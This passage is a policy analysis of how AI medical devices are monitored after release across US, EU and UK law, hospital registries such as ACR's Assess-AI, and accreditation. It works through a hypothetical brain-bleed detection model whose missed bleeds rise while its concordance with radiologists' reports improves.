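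Supporters most often argue from cost. A monitoring programme needs staff, software and agreements with hospitals before it produces any results, and a start-up with one product has less revenue to cover these costs than a company with fifty. Coleman and Pencina warn against rules that only the best-funded companies can meet. They also argue that if every hospital validated every product for itself, the country could spend far more on validation than it cost to develop the products. The cost argument assumes that the costs are largely fixed and that companies could not share them, for instance through a registry. It is plausible, but Coleman and Pencina give no estimate of what monitoring would cost a small firm. A small firm also has fewer users to complain, so faults in its products may take longer to find under its present duties.

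The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argues that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may carry lower risk and not need special monitoring. A locked model cannot learn something harmful from new patients. But the argument depends on the model's surroundings staying much the same, or on someone noticing when they change. Kopanitsa followed four models that were not retrained, and all became less well calibrated. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that a locked model needs checking mainly when something around it changes.

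Manufacturers also say, with good reason, that they lack the data to monitor their products. They don't control the hospitals where the products run, and without hospital records they could not meet a duty to report sensitivity at every site. This objection holds only while access to those records stays as limited as it is now, and contracts or privacy-protecting software could widen it. Limited access also weakens the case for existing duties, because a company that cannot see outcomes depends on hospitals to report faults. The American Hospital Association reasonably says that the "black box" nature of many AI systems makes flaws hard for hospitals to find, and that some rural hospitals lack the staff for continuing checks.

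The last argument is about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to a later FDA paper on generative devices, warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. It adds that sharp boundaries between risk categories would tempt companies to design with the boundary in mind instead of the risk. Coleman and Pencina foresee queues for scarce specialists if every AI device needed certification. Delay harms patients only if the tools help them, and Lunde found very few tools with published studies of patient outcomes. Monitoring that begins after release also need not delay a product, unless FDA has to approve the monitoring plan first. The hospital association thinks good monitoring plans could speed up clearance by letting companies cover more uses in one application.

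All these arguments depend on there being a manufacturer that already has duties under device rules. Coleman and Pencina themselves describe a large grey area, including sepsis tools that hospitals build for their own use and the prediction tools that Epic supplies with its record software. They write that FDA does not review these tools and that it is unclear who is responsible for monitoring them. The hospital association wants FDA to confirm that any new standards would not apply to decision-support software that falls outside the definition of a device.

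## The case for a monitoring duty that regulators enforce

US device rules require manufacturers to collect feedback and correct faults, but each company decides how hard to look for them. Supporters of an enforced duty want the law to set out what manufacturers and hospitals must measure, how often, and who sees the results. They also want regulators to have the power to penalise those who do not comply, because manufacturers and hospitals both have reasons not to look for faults.

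### Why companies and hospitals may not look

Suppose the maker of the brain-bleed model checks the model's performance in use and finds that sensitivity has fallen to 85% at hospitals with the new scanner. The maker has to warn its customers, probably report the correction to FDA, and pay to retrain the model. Lawyers for a patient with a missed bleed could cite the warning. A competitor whose model has the same fault, but who has never checked, avoids all of this and can truthfully tell buyers that it knows of no problem.

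A hospital that checks its AI must pay staff to label scans. If it finds a fault, it must decide whether to re-read old scans and what to tell patients. Much of the benefit goes to other hospitals with the same scanner, which pay nothing towards the check. Even a conscientious hospital therefore has reason to check less than would be best for patients across all hospitals.

Voluntary programmes can also end without anyone outside noticing. For example, the analyst who runs the monthly check may leave and nobody take over, while the model keeps producing flags. If the law sets a date for each report, the regulator can notice when one is missing and demand it without first showing that the model has harmed someone. If every company has the same duty, a careful company also no longer bears costs that its competitors avoid.

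The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model four years after the Michigan researchers criticised it, so hospitals don't always act on public criticism. Some may have had good reasons to keep it, such as the cost of retraining the new version. Companies and hospitals also have their own reasons to monitor models, including their reputations and concern for patients. Supporters of a duty need only show that these reasons are too weak or too uneven to rely on.

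### What European radiologists asked for

EU law already requires manufacturers to gather experience with their devices "actively and systematically". But some makers of imaging AI rely on hospitals to volunteer performance data from time to time, according to *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology. The paper cites a survey in which only 29% of respondents who used AI devices, and 10% of those who did not, considered themselves familiar with the device rules and post-market surveillance.

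The society reached its recommendations by a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote on draft statements, the organisers revise the ones that fall short, and the experts vote again. Fourteen experts voted on 13 statements, each of which needed 75% agreement to pass. Eight passed in the first round and four more after revision.

The panel wants each AI device to come with a monitoring platform that works from the day a hospital switches the device on. The platform would show current performance beside the accuracy the company measured before release, including the margin of error. The company would review the data periodically, for instance every 6 to 12 months, and present its findings to hospitals. Any hospital using the device could ask for the combined results from all hospitals that use it. The panel wants hospitals to collect the data through dedicated staff and partly automated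 systems, because voluntary reports from individual doctors are unreliable. It also wants common technical standards, so that a department with products from ten companies does not need ten monitoring systems.

With such a platform, the radiologists in the brain-bleed case could have seen a sensitivity of 85% beside the original 95% and asked whether other hospitals had the same problem. But the platform can show sensitivity only if someone supplies the confirmed diagnoses. Software that reconstructs images with AI is even harder to monitor, because the department has nothing to compare those images with unless it also keeps versions made without AI.

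These recommendations are expert opinion, and Cuocolo and colleagues do not test whether such platforms catch more faults. The experts came from the society's own committees, and radiologists would receive the information largely at companies' expense. The recommendations also include no penalty for a company that fails to supply the platform.

### The UK Commission's proposals

The UK's National Commission, which published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, recommends penalties. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission wants continuous monitoring of AI devices throughout their working lives instead of a single approval. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a set process for reporting deterioration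 and emerging risks. The Commission also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report suspected problems with medicines and devices.

In *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, Robinson (2026) also reports a recommendation that MHRA be able to identify AI devices in use, including their versions. A regulator that learns of a fault in one version needs to know which hospitals are running it. The public would be able to search for safety information about a specific device, including adverse incidents. MHRA already publishes something similar for medicines.

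HTN describes the proposed fines for manufacturers as penalties for failing to comply with legal requirements. Coates (2026), in the Press Association report *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches*, describes them as penalties for failing to comply and putting patients at risk. If MHRA had to show a risk to patients before fining a company, it might be unable to fine one that had stopped monitoring, because there would be no data to show a risk.

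For hospitals, the Commission relies mainly on contracts and support. A contract between the manufacturer and the hospital would set out each side's commitments and risk controls, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Health departments would provide tools for hospitals to judge whether they are ready to use a product. A contract can be very specific, but the MHRA is not a party to it and ordinarily could not enforce it.

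The Commission also wants surveillance to be proportionate to each device's risks, benefits and uncertainties. ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, welcomed the emphasis on proportionate and predictable rules. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists particularly welcomed the support for monitoring after release. ABHI and the president may find it harder to agree when MHRA has to decide how many cases a year a company must check.

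The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, as MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms. Acceptance does not itself create a duty or a fine. Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) reports that MHRA was due to publish draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a plan for carrying out all the recommendations by spring 2027. The government will also explore staged authorisation, in which new tools enter use under safeguards while evidence accumulates. MHRA has opened applications for a third round of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods on real products. This round will focus on post-market surveillance, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

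Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed. Fining manufacturers does not provide hospitals with the analysts to do that monitoring.

### What US regulators can compel

FDA has several powers over a device after release, but most depend on a reported harm, a decision about one product or a choice by the manufacturer.

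| Tool | Trigger | Whom it binds | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event reporting | A death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | Manufacturers; hospitals for deaths and serious injuries only | A report, normally within 30 days for manufacturers and 10 working days for hospitals |
| Section 522 order | An FDA decision about an eligible device, such as one whose failure would probably have serious health consequences | The manufacturer | A surveillance study under a plan that FDA approves, normally for up to three years |
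| Conditions of authorisation | FDA's decision on a premarket approval, or its rules for a type of device | Manufacturers covered by the approval or rules | Further studies, tests or reports |
| Change control plan | The manufacturer's choice to propose one | A manufacturer that uses its plan | Tests and documentation for the changes it lists |
| Mandatory recall | An FDA finding that the device would probably cause serious harm or death | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | An end to distribution, a notice telling users to stop, and later a recall |
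| Warning letter | Significant violations, often found at an inspection | The company that receives it | Nothing by itself, though FDA may follow it with seizure, a court order or fines |

The Section 522 order comes closest to what supporters want. If the device met the legal criteria, FDA could order the company to measure its brain-bleed model's sensitivity at 20 hospitals for three years. But FDA has to issue these orders product by product, and they do not require hospitals to provide data.

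FDA can require further studies as a condition of premarket approval, but very few AI devices take that route. Most take the 510(k) route, where continuing duties come mainly from general rules and from "special controls" for each type of Class II device. The special controls for software that triages scans cover testing before sale and labelling, but they do not set a minimum sensitivity for later use.

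Change control plans cover updates, so a company that is authorised to retrain its model but never does may have no obligations under the plan, even as the model gets worse.

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle encourages manufacturers to describe in their submissions how they will monitor performance after release, where monitoring helps control a risk. Neither draft nor final FDA guidance legally binds companies. A company that promises monthly checks in its own procedures has a quality-system duty to follow them, but FDA might not discover until its next inspection that the checks had stopped.

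Recalls also depend largely on manufacturers, which start most of them voluntarily. A software recall may mean an update or a warning while the product stays in use. FDA can order a recall, but the required probability of serious harm or death would be hard to establish from a gradual loss of accuracy.

### What EU law requires and when

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation gives manufacturers a more explicit duty to look for problems. As Cuocolo and colleagues explain, Article 83 requires a surveillance system suited to the device and its risk. Articles 87 to 89 require the manufacturer to report serious incidents and trends in less serious ones, and to investigate. The manufacturer's surveillance plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing the device's risks and benefits. For the brain-bleed model, one indicator could be sensitivity, with a threshold of 90%. However,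 the manufacturer proposes the threshold, and the Regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to measure sensitivity at every hospital.

Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for Class IIa and every year for Classes IIb and III. National authorities can require a company to correct, restrict or withdraw a device that presents an unacceptable risk. Each member state sets its own penalties, so the penalty for the same missing report could be much higher in one country than in another.

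The AI Act would add duties specific to AI. Article 72 would require the company to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, although a medical device company could build this into its existing surveillance. Article 26 would require hospitals to follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A hospital with reason to think the system presents a risk would have to suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Neither US nor British device law imposes such a broad monitoring duty on hospitals.

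Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A model that illegally disadvantaged one ethnic group might qualify. If a model missed a bleed and the patient was injured as a result, the company would report it under the Medical Devices Regulation instead.

AI companies and deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. This maximum applies to the duty to have a quality system, which must include post-market monitoring, but Article 72 itself is not on the list of provisions that carry it. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a country could exempt its public hospitals from fines entirely.

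The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They might never apply directly, because the European Commission's proposed revision of the device law, published in December 2025, would take medical devices out of most of the AI Act (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?*, 2026). The Commission would then have to write AI requirements under the device law that take the Act's high-risk rules into account.

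EU legislators could have done something similar in the Omnibus but did not. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the trade association MedTech Europe, reports that the European Parliament supported moving the requirements into device law, but the Council, which represents member states, insisted on keeping both sets of rules. MedTech Europe is now pressing for the change in the device-law revision, which was still under way in May 2026. It argues that the AI Act adds paperwork to already rigorous rules without making devices safer.

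This argument is fairly strong for manufacturers, because they already have surveillance duties under the device law. It is weaker for hospitals, because device law mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. If a revision removed Article 26, hospitals could have no equivalent duty unless legislators wrote a new one.

### Great Britain's surveillance regulations

Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers selling devices in Great Britain have had to follow new surveillance regulations, which resemble the EU's. Manufacturers must have a plan for collecting data on devices in use, report serious incidents within set deadlines, look for trends and produce periodic reports. The rules apply to devices with either the UKCA or the CE mark, but they don't require hospitals to monitor anything.

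Under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, MHRA can issue notices to demand information, require compliance or restrict the supply of a device. Ignoring a notice is a criminal offence. But prosecution is a heavy response to a late performance report. Companies may reasonably doubt that MHRA would attempt it, so a moderate fine would be a more credible threat.

### Clinical AI that no device regulator can reach

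Stronger device powers would not apply to software that isn't legally a device. In the United States, that includes decision-support tools that meet all four conditions Congress set, and most administrative software. FDA could end its enforcement discretion for the risk calculators it has chosen not to regulate, but only Congress can change the legal definition of a device.

A different US agency, the federal office for health information technology, has had some influence over prediction tools within electronic records. From January 2025, its rules required vendors of certified record systems to give hospitals specified information about the prediction tools they supply, including how the vendor checked each tool's validity over time. For a product like Epic's sepsis model, this came closer to federal oversight of monitoring than anything FDA did, though it set no minimum level of accuracy.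 In December 2025 the office proposed removing this "model card" requirement in a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. Hospitals that wanted the information would then have to negotiate for it.

In Britain, the clearest example is ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts notes. HTN reports MHRA guidance that a product is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A note that omits an allergy could still harm a patient. These products are spreading fast. Robinson reports that one company, Heidi, is to supply 1,239 GP practices in the English Midlands and more than 70,000 clinicians in 15 hospital and community trusts.

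Models that hospitals build for themselves are another gap. The EU allows a hospital to make devices for its own patients under certain conditions, including that it reviews experience with them and corrects problems. British device regulations generally do not cover software that a hospital makes and uses only within its own organisation. Coleman and Pencina describe responsibility for such models in the United States as unclear.

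Regulators have authority over some products but give them little attention. In Britain, manufacturers can declare low-risk devices to be Class I and register them without an independent check. The Commission found that many AI products enter the market this way and that regulators have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits.

Governments could bring more software under the device rules, but that would also impose premarket requirements on products that may need only occasional checks. They could instead put the monitoring duty on hospitals, regardless of who made the software. US hospitals that treat Medicare patients must already run quality improvement programmes, and English hospitals must provide safe care to keep their registration with the Care Quality Commission. Regulators could specify AI checks under these general duties. Hospitals would then bear the cost, including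 those with no staff to do the checks.

### One breach, from notice to return

Suppose a regulator or contract requires the brain-bleed model to have a sensitivity of at least 90%. The hospital has 500 patients with bleeds in a year, so the model must catch at least 450. With the new scanner it catches 425. For now, this example assumes the hospital had enough scans to be sure that sensitivity fell.

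The hospital notifies the manufacturer, which has 30 days to explain. The manufacturer investigates and finds the same problem at other hospitals with that scanner. The hospital now restricts the model's use. Radiologists still read flagged scans first, but they must read each remaining head scan within an hour instead of leaving it for later. When the manufacturer misses its deadline for a fix, the regulator suspends the model on the new scanner. Other hospitals can keep using it with older scanners.

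The manufacturer then retrains the model, and the hospital runs it with its flags hidden from staff. The retrained model catches 94% of bleeds, so the hospital puts it back into service and checks it monthly for six months.

No jurisdiction has a single law that sets out this sequence. The closest legal basis for each step is as follows:

| Step | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
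| Hospital checks sensitivity | None in device law | AI Act Article 26 requires monitoring from August 2028, but not this measure | None in device law |
| Hospital notifies manufacturer | Event reporting, for deaths and serious injuries | AI Act Article 26, from August 2028, if there is a risk or serious incident | None in device law |
| Manufacturer notifies regulator | Event reporting, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | Device law Articles 87 and 88 | 2025 surveillance regulations |
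| Regulator investigates | FDA inspection powers | Device law Article 94 | Powers under the 2021 Act |
| Use is restricted | Usually the manufacturer's own correction; FDA can order warnings to users for serious risks | Device law Article 95 | Notice under the 2021 Act |
| Use is suspended | Mandatory recall power | Device law Article 95; AI Act Article 26 for hospitals, from August 2028 | Notice under the 2021 Act, mainly against supply |
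| Model returns to service | Change control plan or new submission, if the update needs one; no set test in use | Notified body review of significant changes; no set test in use | Approved body review of significant changes; no set test in use |

Regulators have the most power in the middle of the sequence. None of the three systems sets a general minimum sensitivity for this model or currently gives hospitals a specific duty to measure its sensitivity. A regulator with strong powers to suspend a device may therefore never learn that it should use them.

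The middle steps are also harder to use than they look. A radiologist reads every scan, so the manufacturer could argue that the device's 75 misses a year caused short delays and no serious harm. That argument might defeat a mandatory recall in the United States. EU law gives the regulator more grounds to act, because it counts deterioration in a device's performance as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The manufacturer would have to report the deterioration if it might lead to serious harm, or if less serious incidents had increased significantly.

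A contract could supply most of what the law leaves out, including the floor, the 30-day deadline, the hospital's right to suspend the model and the test the model must pass before it returns to use. A large health system might win such terms from a vendor, but a small rural hospital probably would not. That is one reason to put minimum terms into law.

### Whether penalties discourage honest reporting

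Opponents worry that penalties would punish the companies that monitor most carefully. If regulators fine a manufacturer whenever sensitivity falls below 90%, a company that checks thousands of scans and reports 85% will pay a fine, while a competitor with the same fault and no monitoring will not. A public incident database could make this worse, since a buyer might see twenty incidents for the careful company and none for the other.

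Regulators could answer this by fining companies that fail to report, rather than those that report poor results. The company that sent nothing would be fined, while the company that reported 85% would only have to fix its model. For this to work, the law must specify when the report is due and what it must contain. Regulators could also publish the number of cases each company checked beside its incidents, so that buyers could tell a safe product from an unexamined one.

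US law already has some protections of this kind. The FDA generally cannot fine a company for breaking quality-system or event-reporting rules unless the breach was significant or knowing, or created a risk to public health. A manufacturer's event report is not automatically an admission that its device caused the harm. Private parties cannot use a hospital's report in a civil lawsuit unless the person who made the report knew it was false.

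Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental, non-criminal violations that they report promptly. Under a similar rule for clinical AI, regulators could waive penalties for a company that promptly reported a fall in accuracy and still punish one that concealed it.

England also separates some safety investigations from enforcement. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) does not assign blame, and the law restricts the disclosure of what people tell its investigators. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, welcomed the Commission's attention to both clear accountability and learning. HSSIB has begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals, so it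 can examine products that may fall outside MHRA's powers, but it cannot fine anyone or order a product off the market.

These replies address the fear of fines better than the fear of lost sales or lawsuits. A company that reports a serious fault may still lose customers, even if the regulator is lenient. It might therefore comply by reporting the most flattering figure. In the brain-bleed case, the model's positive predictive value rose while its missed bleeds tripled, so a manufacturer free to choose its own measure could truthfully report an improvement.

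## The case for shared monitoring by hospitals and registries

Supporters of shared monitoring want hospitals to check the AI they use and pool the results in a registry, a database that gathers the same information from many sites. Manufacturers say they lack the data to monitor their own products, and device regulators have no authority over much clinical AI. Hospitals hold most of the data and can check any software they run, including models they built themselves. But a hospital working alone cannot tell whether a problem it finds also occurs at other hospitals, so it needs a registry.

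### What hospitals know and can do

In the brain-bleed example, the radiologist's final report on each scan states whether the patient had a bleed. The hospital keeps that report alongside the scan, the model's flag and the details of the scanner. To get the same information, the manufacturer would need a data agreement with every customer.

Hospitals can also see what staff do with a model's output. Pharmacists may have contributed to the benefit MetroHealth reported from its sepsis warnings, which measuring the model's accuracy would not have revealed. Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, said in a speech that even if a hospital requires a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has read, a brief glance may not catch serious errors (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). The hospital can audit its reviewers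 to find out how many errors they catch, which would be difficult for anyone outside.

A hospital can switch a model off the same day, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts, without first proving to anyone that the model is faulty. But somebody needs the authority to do it. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who can override the model for one patient, who can suspend it across a unit and who can bring it back.

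Many hospitals and doctors would prefer someone else to do the monitoring. Medical groups told FDA that manufacturers should be responsible for reporting on AI devices, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to address infrastructure and resource barriers, 24x7 reports. Supporters of registries reply that a registry makes monitoring cheaper, because one organisation can write the definitions and software for everyone.

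### How a registry works

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for US radiologists, launched the Assess-AI registry in November 2024. It covers 12 imaging tasks, including finding brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and broken necks, according to The ICE Community, an imaging trade site. The registry would handle the hypothetical brain-bleed model roughly as follows.

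The hospitals first need common definitions. If one hospital counts old, healing bleeds and another counts only fresh ones, the same model will have a different sensitivity at each. A registry also has to count misses and false alarms separately, because a measure that combines them can improve while the model misses more bleeds. Assess-AI measures concordance, the share of scans on which the model and the radiologist's report agree. With the old scanner, the model missed 25 bleeds and raised 475 false alarms in 10,000 scans, so concordance was 95%. With the new scanner, it missed 75 bleeds and raised 285 false alarms in the same number of scans, so concordance rose to 96.4% although the model missed three times as many bleeds.

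Software installed at the hospital then collects the model's result for each scan, the text of the radiologist's report, the patient's demographics, and technical details such as the scanner and software version. It also helps the hospital remove anything that identifies the patient. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the date of the scan is the only protected health information the registry requires, and staff can preview the data before sending them.

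After the hospital submits the data, the registry uses a large language model to classify each report by whether the radiologist found a bleed, then compares this label with the brain-bleed model's flag. ACR calls the label "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has labelled the scan for the registry. The registry can label every scan this way.

However, small errors in reading reports can matter a lot when the condition is uncommon. If the language model wrongly finds a bleed in 1% of the 9,500 reports that describe none, it creates 95 false bleeds. The brain-bleed model would have flagged about 5 of those scans, so the other 90 would look like misses, on top of the 25 real ones. Hospitals could still compare themselves with each other if the error rate were the same everywhere, but ACR notes that reports differ greatly between institutions and radiologists, so the error rate may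 differ too. ACR says it tests its prompts and monitors the language models' performance. The radiologist may also have seen whether the brain-bleed model flagged the scan before writing the report. If that model misses a bleed and the radiologist then misses it too, the registry will count the case as agreement.

Hospitals could instead share only their findings, as in the four-system sepsis study. This exposes less patient information, but the central team cannot recheck the labels or break down the results in ways that were not planned in advance.

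Assess-AI then compares each hospital with national benchmarks and with similar facilities, such as those in the same region or with the same trauma level. Suppose 40 hospitals use the brain-bleed model, each with 500 bleeds a year, and 10 of them have the new scanner. Sensitivity is 85% at those 10 and 95% at the other 30, so the average is 92.5%, which might not worry anyone. If the registry sorts the results by scanner, it can see that the same fault affects all 10 hospitals, and they can stop looking for causes in their own patients or staff.

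The results then go back to each hospital. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes a tool that lets a hospital reviewer open a discordant case and see the scan, the report and the model's output together. The hospital can re-identify the patient locally without revealing the patient's identity to the registry. In one example, similar to the brain-bleed case, a scanner software upgrade lowers a model's concordance. The hospital finds the link by filtering its results by scanner, then discusses adjustments with its imaging IT staff and the vendor. If necessary, it can pause the model or return to an earlier version. Coombs and Nierengarten work for ACR and Cook helps lead its informatics commission, so this is an insiders' account of how the registry should work. It does not report how many faults the registry has found.

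Manufacturers can also benefit. An ACR official quoted by The ICE Community said the data could help developers work with their customers to improve later versions. The maker of the brain-bleed model would learn which scanner to collect training images from, something it might not have learned from a single complaint.

### How far the main efforts have got

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and others, planned shared monitoring that would extend beyond radiology. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reports that in 2025 CHAI was building a national registry of "model cards", standard descriptions of a model's training data, intended use and fairness. CHAI intended to add a feature through which health systems would report each model's local performance using the same measures. Eleven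 founding systems, including Kaiser Permanente, the Cleveland Clinic and Stanford Medicine, were choosing the measures, and CHAI was still considering how to include monitoring results. A vendor could earn CHAI's "stamp of approval" by filling in the card correctly, but the stamp did not certify the model's performance.

Assess-AI was further along, because ACR built it on systems that thousands of imaging facilities already used to send data to its other registries. Even so, Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* counted only four health systems fully live in the registry some time after its launch, with dozens more signing contracts or setting it up. By then, 22 systems with 965 facilities had joined ARCH-AI, ACR's recognition scheme for sites that use AI responsibly. ARCH-AI is easier to join because a site mainly has to attest that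 it has the right procedures, while the registry needs working connections to the site's imaging and reporting systems.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with CHAI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after deployment, paying more attention to riskier ones, and report safety events confidentially. The guidance was voluntary, and the two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) discusses the Joint Commission's certification rules and an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians had adopted AI.

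The newest effort has federal money. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, describes a nationwide surveillance system with these parts:

- a Clinical AI Advisory Group of US hospitals, with recruitment running through March 2027
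- analysis of more than 12 months of data from devices in use
- interactive dashboards open to the public
- independent evaluation reports

Two weeks before the announcement, Schabacker had described the work more modestly, saying that ECRI would help develop a framework for evaluating devices and was still looking for hospitals to work with. According to Health Data Management, he gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. If ECRI starts collecting data only when recruitment ends, it will not have a full year's results until spring 2028. The contract concerns medical devices, so it may not cover sepsis scores and note-writing tools that FDA does not regulate as devices.

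### Accreditation, contracts and payment

All these efforts rely mainly on hospitals that choose to join, but accreditors, buyers and insurers could make participation nearly compulsory without device regulators needing any new powers.

Accreditors already inspect hospitals. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, accepts Joint Commission accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions for payment. If the Joint Commission made AI monitoring an accreditation standard, a hospital that ignored it would risk losing the accreditation it may rely on to qualify for Medicare payment. The standard could also cover any AI the hospital used, whether or not the law treats it as a medical device.

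ACR has begun to move in this direction. On 1 December 2026 it launched an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). The programme will evaluate governance, deployment and monitoring, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026). The recognition criteria for ARCH-AI include contributing to Assess-AI. If ACR also requires this for accreditation, facilities that want accreditation will have to send data to Assess-AI.

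ACR's council also approved a practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026, a professional guideline written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. According to ACR, it advises facilities to monitor performance and decide in advance when to stop using a model, which it calls "stop rules". The guideline is voluntary, but a patient's lawyer could ask why a hospital didn't follow it. Coombs and colleagues note that good records, in turn, show that a hospital took reasonable care.

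Purchasing contracts can bind the vendor as well. A hospital could refuse to buy the brain-bleed model unless the vendor supplied its results in the registry's format, announced every new version and allowed the hospital to share performance data. The last term matters because a confidentiality clause could otherwise keep the hospital out of the registry. Many US hospitals buy through purchasing groups, which could put the same terms in every contract, including those of small hospitals.

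A national health service has even more power as a buyer. Yesil mentions draft guidance that would limit the NHS to a two-year trial of five prostate cancer imaging tools instead of full adoption. A buyer running such a trial could require data from every site before agreeing to continue.

Tying payment to oversight has worked for other technologies. In 2012 Medicare began covering aortic valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel, on condition that the hospital and its medical team took part in a national registry. Nearly every US hospital that offered the procedure joined. Medicare also pays imaging centres outside hospitals for CT and MRI scans only if an approved body, such as the American College of Radiology, has accredited the centre.

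AI is harder to fit into this arrangement because Medicare pays separately for very few AI tools, so it usually has no AI payment to withhold. It could attach the condition to payment for the scan instead. But a small clinic might then stop using AI rather than pay to monitor it, and its patients would be worse off if the tool was good.

### Volunteers, vendors and private results

The hospitals that join first are unlikely to be typical. CHAI's founding health systems are mostly large and well known, with specialists who can investigate a bad result. A model that does well there may do worse in a rural hospital with older scanners and no informatics team. A registry of volunteer hospitals can still find faults, because a model that fails on a certain scanner at Stanford will probably fail on the same scanner elsewhere. But good results from volunteers are weak evidence that the model is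 safe at hospitals outside the registry.

ACR has tried to make joining affordable. It charges a one-time registration fee of $500 and a participation fee of $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest. These fees are small compared with a radiologist's salary, so staff time is probably the larger obstacle for many sites. Coombs and colleagues say the work is heaviest when a hospital first installs a model and when a scanner or model version changes. CHAI also planned for some of its quality assurance partners to help poorly resourced providers with monitoring. Low fees and outside help won't attract a hospital that sees no reason to look for faults, which is the strongest argument for using accreditation or payment to encourage participation.

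Vendors also have a say in some of these bodies. Microsoft and Google were early members of CHAI. In August 2026, twelve US health systems formed a Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc, whose products they might need to criticise. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that the consortium intends to share evidence and lessons about governance. Vendors need to be involved at some point, because only they can retrain their models and they know best what has changed in each version. Their involvement is riskier when a vendor helps choose the measures or decides what to publish. The maker of the brain-bleed model would have good reason to prefer concordance to sensitivity. A registry could let vendors comment on findings but leave both decisions to people with no stake in the product.

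Bad results may also stay private. Assess-AI's national dashboard is anonymised and combines the data from all vendors, according to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*. It is updated every month, but a hospital choosing between two brain-bleed models could not use it to see which one misses more bleeds. Hospitals may not submit unflattering data if they expect it to be publicised, but that only justifies hiding the names of hospitals, not products. A registry could publish each product's results by version and scanner once enough sites had contributed that none could be identified. ECRI's public dashboards might do this, although it is not yet clear whether they will name products.

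A registry also cannot order anyone to fix a model. If the 10 hospitals with the new scanner all learn that sensitivity is 85%, each can stop using the model on that scanner, and together they can threaten to leave the vendor. They cannot protect patients at a hospital that uses the same scanner but has not joined the registry. If the model is a medical device, a hospital can send the findings to the manufacturer as a complaint, which the manufacturer legally has to review. The same fault reported by ten hospitals on the same scanner is much harder to dismiss as normal error than one missed bleed reported by one radiologist. If the software is not a device, the vendor may have no such duty, and the hospitals can only rely on their contracts or switch the software off.

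## What monitoring should track

Even a monitoring programme that runs well for years can miss a serious fault if it tracks the wrong measure. In the brain-bleed example, agreement between the model and radiologists' reports rose while missed bleeds tripled.

Monitoring can track the data entering the model, the model's output, whether that output is correct, what the clinician does with it, and how the patient fares. The early measures cost little to collect and are available within hours, but a change in them may be harmless. The later measures better reflect whether patients benefit, but they take longer to collect and depend on many factors besides the model.

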